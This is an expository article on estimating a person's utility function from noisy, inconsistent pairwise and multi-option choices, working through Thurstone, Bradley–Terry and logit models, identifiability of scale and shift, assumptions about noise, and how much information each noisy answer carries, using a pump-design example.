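# How noisy and inconsistent choices limit what can be learned about a person's utility function

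## How picks between options are turned into a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every option a person might choose, with higher numbers for options the person values more. Economists, psychologists and engineers estimate these functions from choices because people find it hard to state their own trade-offs. An engineer selecting a pump can usually say which of two candidates is better, but can seldom say how many points of efficiency make up for a kilogram of extra weight. Some design tools therefore repeatedly ask the engineer which of a few candidate designs they prefer, then estimate the utility function that best accounts for the answers.

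Each question of this kind is a query, and the option the designer chooses in answer is the pick. Suppose that the tool holds a score from 0 to 5 for the efficiency of every pump and another for its lightness, and that the designer's utility is

utility = 2 × efficiency score + 1 × lightness score

In this example, a pump's utility is twice its efficiency score plus its lightness score. Pump A scores 4 for efficiency and 2 for lightness, so its utility is 10. Pump B scores 3 on both, so its utility is 9. The utility gap between them, Δ, is 1. The tool is given the scores and has to find the weights, which are 2 for efficiency and 1 for lightness.

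If the designer always picked the pump with the higher utility, every pick would give an inequality that the weights must satisfy. Pump A has one more point of efficiency than B and one less of lightness, so picking A would mean that efficiency has the larger weight. Further picks would narrow the range of possible weights. But a real designer may pick B when shown the same two pumps a week later, and then no set of weights satisfies both inequalities.

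Such reversals are common. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) starts from the premise that an observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) calls inconsistency ubiquitous in economic decisions. Researchers usually account for it with a random-utility model, in which each option's utility includes a random term, redrawn at every query, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Most work on learning from choices is based on one of three versions of this model.

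### Thurstone's model

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. In his account a specimen makes an impression on the observer, the impression fluctuates around a most common value, and the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. Let the fluctuations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for the two pumps. The difference between the two random terms is then normal as well, with standard deviation √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. The designer picks A unless that difference outweighs the utility gap, so

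P(A over B) = Φ(Δ / 1.41σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With σ = 1, a gap of 1 gives A in 76% of picks. Thurstone used the equation in the opposite direction: take the observed proportion, look up the matching point on the normal curve (0.71 for 76%), multiply by 1.41, and the result is the distance between the two specimens on the scale, here 1.

This short equation is the last of five cases, and it leaves out details that the full law includes. In the full law, each specimen has its own spread, and the two fluctuations may be correlated. An observer in a generous mood sees more excellence in both specimens, and the shared increase cancels out when they are compared. Contrast has the opposite effect, because a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse and so exaggerates the difference between them. Thurstone noted that if every pair had its own correlation, there would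 always be more unknowns than equations, so the law can't be solved without simplifying assumptions. The normal curve was also a convention, since Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing that makes the fluctuations normal. He suggested that experiments could test whether some other curve fitted better.

### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula. Every option has a positive number v, its worth, and

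P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already applied the same rule to chess players in the 1920s. To connect it with utility, let the worth of an option be exp(β × utility). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v(A) then gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The consistency parameter β sets how strongly picks follow the utility gap Δ. The odds are the probability of one pick divided by the probability of the other, and their logarithm equals βΔ. When the gap between the two pumps is 1, the designer picks A in 73% of cases if β is 1 and in 95% if β is 3.

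| Utility gap Δ | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive this formula. One starts by requiring that odds multiply along a chain of options. If the odds of A over B are 2.7 to 1, and the odds of B over a third pump are also 2.7 to 1, then the odds of A over the third pump should be the product, about 7.4 to 1. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. Log-odds add up this way along every chain only if each is the difference between two numbers, one for each option, and those numbers behave exactly as β times the options' utilities.

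A second derivation treats the formula as a random-utility model whose random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, instead of a normal one. Hamilton and colleagues explain that an impression is normally distributed if it averages many small stimuli, and often Gumbel-distributed if it follows the largest of them. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms of equal spread follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the formula above. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* lists the properties that the proof needs. These properties also imply that the standard deviation of each random term is 1.28/β, so at β = 1 the noise in a single pump's utility is larger than the gap between A and B, and at β = 3 it is less than half the gap.

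The choice between Thurstone's curve and the logistic one rarely matters much. At β = 1, with the noise set to the same standard deviation in both models, a utility gap of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of being picked under Bradley–Terry and 71% under Thurstone. Fitted models usually agree closely, and *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) cites a comparison on typewriter carbon papers as an example. The curves differ more in the tails. With the same settings and a gap of 6, the designer picks the worse pump about once in 400 queries under Bradley–Terry and about once in 2,000 under Thurstone, so one careless click on an obviously bad design will pull Thurstone's estimates further.

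### The logit model for several options

Tools often show more than two designs at once. The psychologist Duncan Luce approached this case in 1959 through an axiom: the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that the probability of a pick is the option's worth divided by the total worth of everything shown,

P(A) = exp(β × utility of A) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all options shown

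With two options, what economists call the logit model reduces to Bradley–Terry. A third pump, C, that scores 2 for efficiency and 5 for lightness has a utility of 9, the same as B's. If C is added to the options, then at β = 1 the designer picks A 58% of the time and B and C 21% each, but the odds of A over B are still 2.7 to 1.

Gumbel noise also leads to this formula. Bierlaire reduces the problem to two options by comparing A with the best of the rest. The highest of several Gumbel totals is also a Gumbel variable, and its utility is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, divided by β. This combined utility is 9.69 for B and C, which reduces pump A's lead from 1 to 0.31. With a gap of 0.31, the two-option formula gives the same 58%. In his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) reports that the Gumbel is the only distribution that yields the logit when the random terms are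 independent and identically distributed. He also warns that the axiom can fail when two of the options are nearly identical.

Daniel McFadden, an economist, gave the model its best-known practical test in the 1970s, before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) opened around San Francisco. Officials forecast that the railway would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted a logit model to their choices and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. A fitted utility function can thus forecast a total well while some of its weights are wrong, which is a problem when the purpose is to find the weights.

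### Fitting weights to a list of picks

The standard method of fitting the weights is maximum likelihood. For any trial weights, the formula gives the probability of each pick the designer made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the best estimate is the set of weights that makes it largest. Suppose the designer answers the query between A and B 100 times and picks A 73 times, and also answers 100 queries between pumps that differ only by one point of efficiency, picking the more efficient pump 88 times. With β fixed at 1, weights of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 88%, and the likelihood is about 45 million times higher than with weights of 1 and 1, which would make A and B equally attractive. In practice a computer searches for the maximum, usually over many attributes at once. Building an option's utility from weighted attributes is a standard extension of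 Bradley–Terry, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* credits to A. Springall.

Bradley gives the example of a taste test in which tasters made 372 comparisons among four variations of a product, but nobody compared the third with the fourth. The fitted worths of the four variations were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. From these, the model predicts that tasters would prefer the third variation to the fourth about 62% of the time. The model can also be checked against the data, because it has only three free parameters to account for the five pairs that the tasters did compare, and it passed this check. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually passes, and when it fails, the cause is often a characteristic that only some of the items have.

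A tool's builder faces two separate problems, identification and estimation. A quantity is identified if unlimited answers of a given kind would determine it uniquely, assuming the model is right. Estimation concerns how close a limited number of answers will come to it. In the query between A and B, the observed share of A has a standard error of about 4 percentage points after 100 answers and about 0.4 after 10,000, so collecting more answers solves the estimation problem. But even a million answers to that query would reveal only the difference between the two weights. Weights of 5 and 4 give the same gap of 1 as weights of 2 and 1, so the tool has to show different pumps to tell them apart. Some ambiguities remain whichever pumps it shows, including the scale and shift of the utilities.

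### Where the random term comes from

The formulas treat the random term as a single quantity, but it may have several causes. The designer may mean to pick A but click on B. Perception may be imprecise, as in Thurstone's account, so that two efficiency curves look closer together on one day than on another. The designer's taste may also change, so that efficiency counts for more after a meeting about electricity bills. Finally, the designer may care about an attribute that the tool does not record, such as how loud the pump is, which makes a deliberate pick look like noise to an observer.

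People may also vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked subjects the same questions several times. In one treatment the repeats were far apart, and in another they came in a row, after subjects had been told that the questions would repeat. A large majority gave differing answers in both treatments, and people who varied more in one tended to vary more in the other. Slips and shifting tastes don't easily explain why someone would change their answer within a minute or so to a question they know is identical.

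Pooling choices from several people adds another kind of variation. McFadden points out that the same formula describes one person whose utility fluctuates and a population whose members each have their own fixed utility. The two cases may produce similar data even though the goals differ. In a small example that Bradley reports, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. One judge preferred the first diet in 1 comparison out of 10, the other in 7 out of 10. When their choices were pooled, the three diets scored almost equally, and an analyst who treated the remaining variation as noise would have concluded that neither judge had a strong preference.

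Learning depends most on whether the errors average out. Random error varies independently from one answer to the next. If the designer picks B by mistake in 27% of queries, the share of A settles at 73% as answers accumulate, and the formula converts that share back into a gap of 1. Systematic error recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. For example, if the tool prints efficiency in small grey type, the designer may give it half the attention it deserves and effectively weight it at 1. Pumps A and B then look equally good, the picks split evenly, and more answers increase the tool's confidence that efficiency and lightness matter equally.

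The same source can produce either random or systematic error. If loudness varies among the pumps independently of their scores, a designer who dislikes loud pumps will seem erratic, but the estimated weights will still be in roughly the right proportion. If the heavier pumps are also quieter, every pick made for the sake of quiet counts as a pick against lightness, and the estimate for lightness stays too low however long the session runs. So inconsistent picks alone don't show whether noise hides a designer's goals or only delays their discovery. The difference matters to the tool's builder and to any designer who would rather keep those goals private. It depends on how much of the error is random, and on whether the tool's model has the right form for the rest.

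## What unlimited answers determine and what they leave open

Suppose the designer answers every query so many times that only identification problems remain. Some of what the answers still leave undetermined is harmless, such as where the utility scale has its zero. The rest can change the tool's conclusions about a person, and much of it depends on assumptions about the random term that choices alone cannot confirm.

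### Shift and scale

Adding the same number c to the utility of every option does not change the person's choices. The utility gap between pumps A and B becomes (10 + c) − (9 + c), which is still 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on this gap. In the logit model, adding c multiplies every exponential by exp(βc), which cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. A tool therefore has to set the zero point by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists two common conventions, which are to make the utilities sum to zero or to set the utility of one reference option to zero.

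Anything common to all the options in a query cancels in the same way. If every pump comes with a five-year warranty, choices between pumps can't show how much the designer values the warranty, or whether the designer would rather buy no pump at all. A tool can learn the first only by offering a pump without the warranty, and the second only by offering a "none of these" option. A trait of the person choosing also cancels if it adds the same amount to every option's utility. In an example from SAS's *Identification and Specification*, a manual page for statistical software, a traveller's age can affect the choice between car and bus only by changing the difference between the two options' utilities.

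The scale of the utilities is just as arbitrary. With weighted attributes, the log-odds of a pick are

βΔ = β × (efficiency weight × difference in efficiency + lightness weight × difference in lightness)

Doubling β and halving both weights leaves this product unchanged, and with it every probability.

| | Weights 2 and 1, β = 1 | Weights 1 and 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of pump A | 10 | 5 |
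| Utility of pump B | 9 | 4.5 |
| Utility gap Δ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds βΔ | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of picking A | 73% | 73% |
| Ratio of the weights | 2:1 | 2:1 |

In terms of random utility, the right-hand column halves every utility along with every random term. The same pump still ranks first in every query, so no number of observed picks could distinguish the two designers. Bierlaire concludes in *Note on the scale parameter* that the data identify only the products of β and the weights. These products are enough to recover the ratio between the weights, because β cancels when one product is divided by another. Both designers would give up two points of lightness for one point of efficiency.

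Statistical software usually removes the ambiguity by setting β to 1 in the logit model, which makes the standard deviation of each random term 1.28. A program that fits Thurstone's model with a standard deviation of 1 will report smaller weights for the same designer, roughly 1.56 and 0.78. The ratio is again 2:1, but the raw weights from the two programs can't be compared directly.

### Options that no comparisons link

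Some tools estimate a separate utility for every option instead of using attribute scores. Suppose a designer using such a tool compares pumps with pumps and motors with motors, but never a pump with a motor. Adding 5 to the utility of every motor would not change the probability of any answer, so the tool cannot determine whether the best motor is worth more to the designer than the worst pump. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states the general rule that, without comparisons across two groups, no amount of data can rank an item in one group against an item in the other.

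A single query comparing one pump with one motor would join the two scales. More generally, the designer's queries form a graph, with a point for each option and a line between every two options that have been compared. According to *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021), the Bradley–Terry model is identified, up to the usual shift, exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that every option can be reached from every other along the lines. When the number of answers is limited, the shape of the graph also matters. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) relates the estimation error to how efficiently information spreads along the lines, and it spreads inefficiently between two large groups joined by only one query.

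With attribute scores, the tool can place two pumps on one scale even if no chain of comparisons joins them, because the same weights apply to both. It instead needs enough variety in the differences between options. Two weights require at least two queries whose attribute differences are not multiples of each other, and ten weights require ten such queries.

### What random error adds

For a fixed list of options, a designer who never makes mistakes reveals less about their utility function than one who sometimes errs. Suppose a pump D scores 2 for both efficiency and lightness, so that its utility is 6. The gap between A and B is 1, and the gap between B and D is 3. A designer who never errs picks A over B, B over D and A over D every time, so repeating the queries adds no information. Utilities of 10, 9 and 6 fit these picks, but so do 10, 7 and 6, or any other three numbers in descending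 order.

Now suppose the designer makes errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, picking A over B in 73% of queries and B over D in 95%. The corresponding log-odds are 1 and 3, so the utility gap between B and D is three times the gap between A and B. The answers still don't determine the unit of utility, but they now determine the relative sizes of the gaps, because the designer confuses pumps more often when their utilities are closer.

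Maximum likelihood estimation also depends on error. Fang and colleagues explain that if one option wins every comparison, its estimated utility grows without limit, because a higher value always makes the observed choices more probable. They cite Ford's 1957 theorem that finite estimates exist only if, however the options are divided into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one from the other. The data must therefore include some upsets. Programmers often add a penalty on large utilities or a prior distribution, which produces finite estimates even for a designer who never errs, but the penalty or prior then determines the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

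*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) establishes the corresponding result for reward functions, the numerical goals that a learning program maximises. Error-free comparisons between courses of action reveal only their order, but comparisons with logit noise also give information about how much better one is than another.

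Engineers have long used added noise, which they call dither, in a similar way when they convert a signal to coarse digital steps. A device that records only whether a voltage is positive gives the same reading for 0.3 volts as for 3. If engineers first add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 volt, 0.3 volts reads as positive about 62% of the time and 3 volts almost always, so they can estimate the voltage from the average of many readings.

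Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, found a dithering effect in a problem close to learning preferences. They consider a large table of hidden values, such as how much each viewer likes each film. An analyst sees only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down mark for some of the cells. In the simplest case, every hidden value is a number for the viewer multiplied by a number for the film. If two viewers have the numbers 1 and 2, and two films have 3 and −1, the hidden values are 3 and −1 for the first viewer and 6 and −2 for the second. If the viewers instead have 5 and 1, and the films 1 and −4, the values are 5 and −20 for the first viewer and 1 and −4 for the second. Error-free marks show only the signs, which are the same in both tables, so the analyst can't tell the tables apart even after seeing a mark for every cell.

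Once each value has random noise added before its sign is recorded, the problem becomes solvable. The analyst doesn't even need repeated marks for the same cell, because each viewer's number affects a whole row and each film's number a whole column. For normal noise, Davenport and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average squared error. If the largest hidden value is 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the limit is proportional to

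(1 + σ) × exp(1 / (2σ²))

This factor is about 3,700 at σ = 0.25, 11 at σ = 0.5 and 3.3 at σ = 1, then rises to 5.2 at σ = 4. Simulations gave the same pattern. Values reconstructed from 15% of the signs in tables of 500 rows and 500 columns were inaccurate both when there was very little noise and when there was so much that every sign was close to a coin toss.

They also tested the method on 100,000 film ratings from 1 to 5, which they reduced to "above average" or "below average". They predicted 5,000 of these labels from the other 95,000 with 73% accuracy, compared with 60% for a standard method that used the full ratings. No one knows the viewers' true utilities, so this test can't confirm that the recovered values were right. But it suggests that answers as coarse as a simple choice can hold most of the useful information if they are noisy enough.

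### Error-free picks between designs that vary continuously

A gap can also be measured without noise. Suppose that the tool can generate pumps with any combination of scores, and offers the designer a choice between one extra point of efficiency and t extra points of lightness. A designer with weights of 2 and 1 who never errs takes the efficiency whenever t is below 2 and the lightness whenever t is above 2. Two picks, at t = 1.9 and t = 2.1, are enough to place the ratio of the weights between those numbers, and further queries can make the range as narrow as desired.

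This works because lightness provides a scale for measuring efficiency. A fixed list of three pumps provides no such scale, since nothing connects the gap between A and B with the gap between B and D. Here the connection comes from assuming that utility is linear, so that a point of lightness is worth the same to the designer on a heavy pump as on a light one. If that assumption is false, equal differences in lightness may not represent equal differences in utility.

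The idea extends to many attributes. Davenport and colleagues describe a related field, 1-bit compressed sensing, in which researchers reconstruct a signal from the signs of weighted sums of its entries. Here the signal is the list of weights, each weighted sum is the utility gap in one query, and its sign is the designer's pick. The reconstruction recovers the direction of the weights (the ratios between them) but not their overall size. When only s of d weights differ from zero, the number of signs needed grows in proportion to s × log(d/s), so adding irrelevant attributes requires few extra queries. The known guarantees cover weighted sums drawn at random from a bell curve or a similar distribution, and the pumps in a real catalogue may not vary that much.

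In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) study when a growing set of choices leads to the true utility function, without assuming that utility is linear. The choices are between bets that pay different sums of money in different circumstances. They show that choices may not reveal a person's utility function even if the person's complete preferences are compatible with only one function of a certain type. Decision theorists often conclude from such uniqueness that choices can reveal the function, but some sequences of utility functions fit larger and larger sets of choices without ever approaching the function that produced them, or any equivalent function.

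Their remedy is to assume that a bet that pays more in every circumstance is better. For many standard theories of choice under uncertainty, this is enough to make the estimated functions approach the true one. This holds even when people make mistakes, whether or not the mistakes follow a particular formula such as the logit. People only have to pick the option they prefer more often than the other, by a margin that never shrinks to zero. A design tool could use a similar assumption, since a pump that is more efficient and just as light should never be worse.

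### The noise distribution is an assumption

For a fixed list of options, the sizes of the gaps depend on the curve that converts shares into utilities. Nobody observes the random terms, so the tool's builder has to choose the curve. We can convert the same two shares as before, 73% for A over B and 95% for B over D, using three different distributions for the noise in the gap. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails, would suit a designer who is occasionally wildly wrong.

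| Assumed distribution of the noise | Gap between B and D, as a multiple of the gap between A and B | Predicted share of A over D |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Thurstone) | 2.7 | 98.9% |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 3.0 | 98.2% |
| Cauchy | 7.5 | 95.8% |

An analyst can check the choice against the last column. With enough answers, the observed share of A over D will match at most one of these predictions. Longer lists allow more checks of this kind, like the one that Bradley's taste test passed. An analyst can even leave the curve unspecified and estimate it along with the weights. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compared such an estimator with the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in simulations, with one weight fixed at 1 to set the scale. The Bradley–Terry estimates usually had the smaller bias when the noise was logistic, but the flexible estimator did better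 when it was not.

These checks also assume that the noise has the same distribution in every query. If each pair of pumps can have its own noise distribution, any set of shares is compatible with any set of utilities. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes it as a well-known but rarely stated fact that, without assumptions about the noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences.

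A person can pick the option with the lower average utility in a clear majority of queries. Suppose pump B is better than pump A by 1 on average, but the designer's judgement of A varies. On 73% of days it is 2 above its average, and on the other 27%, when someone has to carry the pump up a ladder, it is 5.4 below. These deviations average out to zero. A is ahead by 1 on 73% of days, so the designer picks it in 73% of queries. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that lopsided noise of this kind arises naturally in models where a person's tastes fluctuate.

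Each additional assumption makes more of the utility function recoverable from picks between options on a fixed list:

| Assumption about the noise in the utility gap | What unlimited picks then reveal |
|---|---|
| Averages zero | Nothing |
| Symmetric around zero | Which option is better in each pair the designer has compared |
| Symmetric, and the same in every query | Also the order of two options that the designer has compared only with a third |
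| Symmetric, the same in every query, and of known shape | Also the relative sizes of the gaps |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that data on how long a person takes to answer each question can replace some of these assumptions. Without such data, an analyst can at least report how far a conclusion depends on the assumptions. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) takes this approach to experiments in which people both choose between options and state what each is worth to them. Since an experimenter doesn't know the distribution of noise in either the choices or the stated values, the paper derives every combination of results that could arise under the distributions its assumptions permit.

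The assumption made about noise has changed the conclusions of real studies. Economists have argued for decades about whether people facing risk maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2000 analysis by Buschena and Zilberman. When the two economists assumed that the noise had the same variance in every query, their data favoured alternatives to expected utility. When they let the variance differ between queries, none of the alternatives improved on expected utility. Both analyses used the same choices, so the conclusions differed only because of the assumption about noise.

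### Differences between people

Comparing several people is harder because their choices determine only the product of β and the weights. Suppose one designer's fitted weights are 2 and 1, and a colleague's are 4 and 2. The colleague may care twice as much about both attributes, or may care the same amount and answer with half the noise. Asking them both the same query twice doesn't help, because how often a person's two answers agree depends on the same product. If the colleague's fitted weights were 1 and 2 instead, no change of scale would turn one set into the other, so the two would have different priorities.

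Many researchers have used large surveys to try to separate differences in people's weights from differences in their consistency. The usual model lets the weights vary randomly from person to person. More elaborate versions add a scale factor that also varies, and treat its spread as a measure of how much people differ in consistency. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these efforts are misguided. A scale factor raises or lowers all of a person's weights together, so it makes the weights correlate across a population. A model that allows correlated weights can reproduce this pattern without a separate factor. The elaborate versions often fit the data better, but Hess and Rose attribute the improvement to the more flexible distributions that result from multiplying two random quantities.

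Leaving the correlation out causes a different error. A model that makes each weight vary independently cannot represent people who differ only in how consistent they are, so it fits them by spreading out the individual weights. This exaggerates how much people disagree about the relative importance of efficiency and lightness.

Hess and Rose exempt two kinds of study from their criticism. The first relates the scale to something measurable, such as a characteristic of the respondent or the choice task, although unmodelled differences in taste can still distort the result. The second adds another source of data on the same people. Both use information beyond the choices themselves. These approaches also matter for a single designer, whose β may vary from one query to the next.

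### When tastes change from day to day

The discussion so far has assumed that a designer has one utility function, with noise added to it. If the randomness comes from changing tastes, the designer has a different utility function each day, and the tool has to find out how often each one applies. The designer's choices may not determine these frequencies either. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) cites a 1998 result by Fishburn that different distributions of tastes can produce identical choices.

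Suppose two designers choose among four pumps, W, X, Y and Z, and make no errors. The first ranks them W, X, Y, Z on half of all days and X, W, Z, Y on the other half. The second ranks them W, X, Z, Y on half of all days and X, W, Y, Z on the other half. Their choice frequencies are the same for every query. If a query includes W and X, each is chosen half the time. If it includes only one of them, that pump is always chosen, and a query between Y and Z splits evenly. But on days when W ranks first, the first designer prefers Y to Z and the second prefers Z to Y. If those are the days when low noise matters, the tool can't determine whether low noise favours Y or Z.

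Richer queries can solve the problem. Let the worst pump have utility 0, the best 1, and a middling pump a utility u that changes from day to day. The designer chooses between the middling pump and a lottery that yields the best pump with probability t and the worst otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is t, so the designer takes it on days when u is below t. Repeating the query for every t shows how often u falls below each value, which gives its whole distribution. With several middling pumps, each query of this type, repeated for every t, reveals the distribution of one weighted sum of their utilities. Cramér and Wold proved that the distributions of all such sums determine the joint distribution. The distribution of tastes is therefore unique if the person maximises expected utility on every occasion, as Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006.

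Lin tests how far this extends to people who don't maximise expected utility. Uniqueness holds in a model where outcomes that disappoint a person count differently from outcomes that please. It fails in a slightly different model where each prize has its own weight as well as its own utility, but only when there are four or more prizes. The two models are about equally simple, and Lin regards what produces uniqueness as an open question.

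All these results assume that changing taste is the only source of randomness. If the designer also misclicks or misjudges, the tool has to separate shifting tastes from ordinary noise. A common compromise is to assume a few types of taste, each with its own Bradley–Terry noise. Fang and colleagues report that two types can be identified, except in special cases, from answers for every pair of at least five options. But if the data consist of complete rankings of five options, three types are too many to identify.

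### Using lotteries to set a unit

Lotteries also let the tool measure the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities when a designer's taste is stable. The tool sets the utility of pump D to 0 and that of A to 1, then asks the designer to choose between B for certain and a lottery between A and D. If the original utilities of A, B and D are 10, 9 and 6, the designer is indifferent when the chance of A is 75%, because 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. B therefore has a utility of 0.75 on the new scale. The tool finds the point of indifference by looking for where the designer's picks split evenly, which requires only that the noise be symmetric or absent.

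The consistency parameter β now has a definite meaning. It is the log-odds that the designer picks the best option over the worst, which is 4 in this example. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses the same convention and proves that it makes β identifiable, given the options' expected utilities, as long as those utilities differ within some query. In practice, though, identification may help little. Helzner simulated choices whose outcome probabilities the analyst doesn't know, then replaced some of them with lotteries whose probabilities the analyst does know. In theory this identifies the utilities, but with the same total number of choices, it narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1%. Helzner leaves to future work whether lotteries designed for the purpose would do better.

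The unit changes when the two options that define it change. If the tool moves from a catalogue of very different pumps to one of near-identical pumps, the difference in utility between the worst and best pumps shrinks, and a β of 4 no longer represents the same degree of consistency. Helzner therefore compares β only between studies that share a set of outcomes.

Using lotteries also brings in the assumption that the same utilities describe both how often the designer confuses two pumps, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and which risks they will accept. In the example, both methods put B three quarters of the way from D to A. But a cautious designer might prefer B for certain until the chance of A reached 90%, and still confuse the pumps exactly as often as before. The lotteries would then put B at 0.9 and the errors would put it at 0.75, and neither measurement would be wrong. Helzner's model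 makes this assumption, as such models usually do. So does a tool that learns from picks between finished designs and then recommends a risky prototype.

### When the missing scale matters

Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless if every utility function that fits the data leads to the same result in the application. By this test, not knowing the scale of the weights is harmless for a tool that only has to find the best design, because weights of 2 and 1 rank every possible pump in the same order as weights of 1 and 0.5. It also doesn't affect the trade-off between efficiency and lightness, or forecasts of further picks, which depend only on the product of β and the weights. Bierlaire adds that the scale still exists when the data don't identify it, and that this becomes important when someone applies the model in a new setting. For example, a designer who makes the final purchase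 more carefully than they answered the queries has a higher β during the purchase, so the tool's forecast will be too close to even odds.

Deciding when to stop asking does require a unit of utility. Suppose that, with β set to 1, the tool calculates that ten more queries would raise the expected utility of the chosen pump by 0.3. If the designer's real β is 2, the gain is 0.15 on their own scale, and neither number can be compared with ten minutes of their time. Including price among the attributes avoids this problem. If a saving of €100 has a fitted weight of 0.5, the expected gain is worth €60 whatever β is, and the tool can compare this with the designer's hourly rate. Hess and Rose describe models that estimate such money values directly, as the ratio of each attribute's weight to the weight of cost.

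Money values don't show how satisfaction compares between people, since €100 may matter far more to one person than to another. Suppose two designers must share a pump, and the tool adds up their utilities. The first designer has fitted weights of 2 and 1, and the second has fitted weights of 1 and 3. With these weights, choosing A instead of B gives the first designer a gain of 1 and the second a loss of 2, so the total is higher for B. But if the second designer's β is really 4, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, their loss is only 0.5, and the total is higher for A. The right choice of pump depends on how much of the second designer's decisiveness comes from strong feelings and how much from steady answers, which unlimited picks from both designers would not reveal.

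## How much one noisy answer reveals

Even when unlimited answers would settle a question, a designer may have time for only a few dozen queries, so what can be learned depends on how much each answer reveals. This is simplest to analyse when the Bradley–Terry model is right, all the errors are random and the tool knows β. If β is unknown or uneven, the answers reveal even less.

### Bits about which option is better

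Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If a statement is true with probability p, the uncertainty about it is its entropy,

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy H(p) is 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. Suppose the tool starts with equal probabilities that pump A or pump B is better, which is one bit of uncertainty. The designer, who picks the better pump with probability p, picks A. The tool should now assign probability p to A being better, which leaves H(p) bits of uncertainty, so the pick has supplied 1 − H(p) bits. That is 0.53 bits for a designer who is right 90% of the time, 0.19 bits at 75% and 0.03 bits at 60%.

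As choices become noisier, the information in each one falls much faster than accuracy does. A designer who is right 60% of the time beats chance by 10 percentage points, a quarter of the margin of one who is right 90% of the time, but each pick provides only about an eighteenth as much information. When accuracy is close to 50%, the information in a pick is proportional to the square of the margin over chance.

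A pick supplies less than 1 − H(p) when the tool already assigns a higher probability to one option being better. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the general rule in *Asking Easy Questions*. The expected information in an answer is the uncertainty about what the person will pick, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's utilities were known. Suppose the tool assigns a 90% probability to A being better, and the designer picks the better option 75% of the time. The predicted probability of the designer picking A is then 70%. H(70%) is 0.88 and H(75%) is 0.81, so another answer yields only 0.07 bits on average.

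### How many answers it takes to find the better option

Suppose the tool has the size of the gap between two pumps but not its direction. Each pick of A adds βΔ to the log-odds that A is better, and each pick of B subtracts the same amount. With βΔ = 1, the designer picks the better pump 73% of the time, which moves the log-odds towards the truth by 1. The other 27% of picks move them away from it by 1, so the average gain is 0.46 per answer.

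Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses this average to derive a lower bound on the number of answers. Any method that keeps the chance of error at or below α, whichever pump is better, needs at least

n = 2(1 − 2α)² / (βΔ × tanh(βΔ/2))

answers. The denominator is the average gain in log-odds, because tanh(βΔ/2) equals the difference between the two probabilities, here 73% − 27%. For an error rate of 5%, the tool needs at least 4 answers when βΔ = 1. It needs at least 325 when βΔ = 0.1, where the designer picks the better pump only 52.5% of the time. For small gaps the bound grows as 1/(βΔ)², so a gap ten times smaller costs a hundred times as many answers.

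These numbers are minimums for any method, and the tool may need more answers. If it asks a fixed number of times and goes with the majority, it needs 11 answers at βΔ = 1 and about 1,080 at βΔ = 0.1. It needs fewer if it stops as soon as one pump is far enough ahead. At βΔ = 1, a lead of three picks puts the odds at 20 to 1 in favor of the leading pump, and reaching that lead takes about six answers on average. At βΔ = 0.1, the tool needs a lead of 30 picks, which takes about 540 answers on average.

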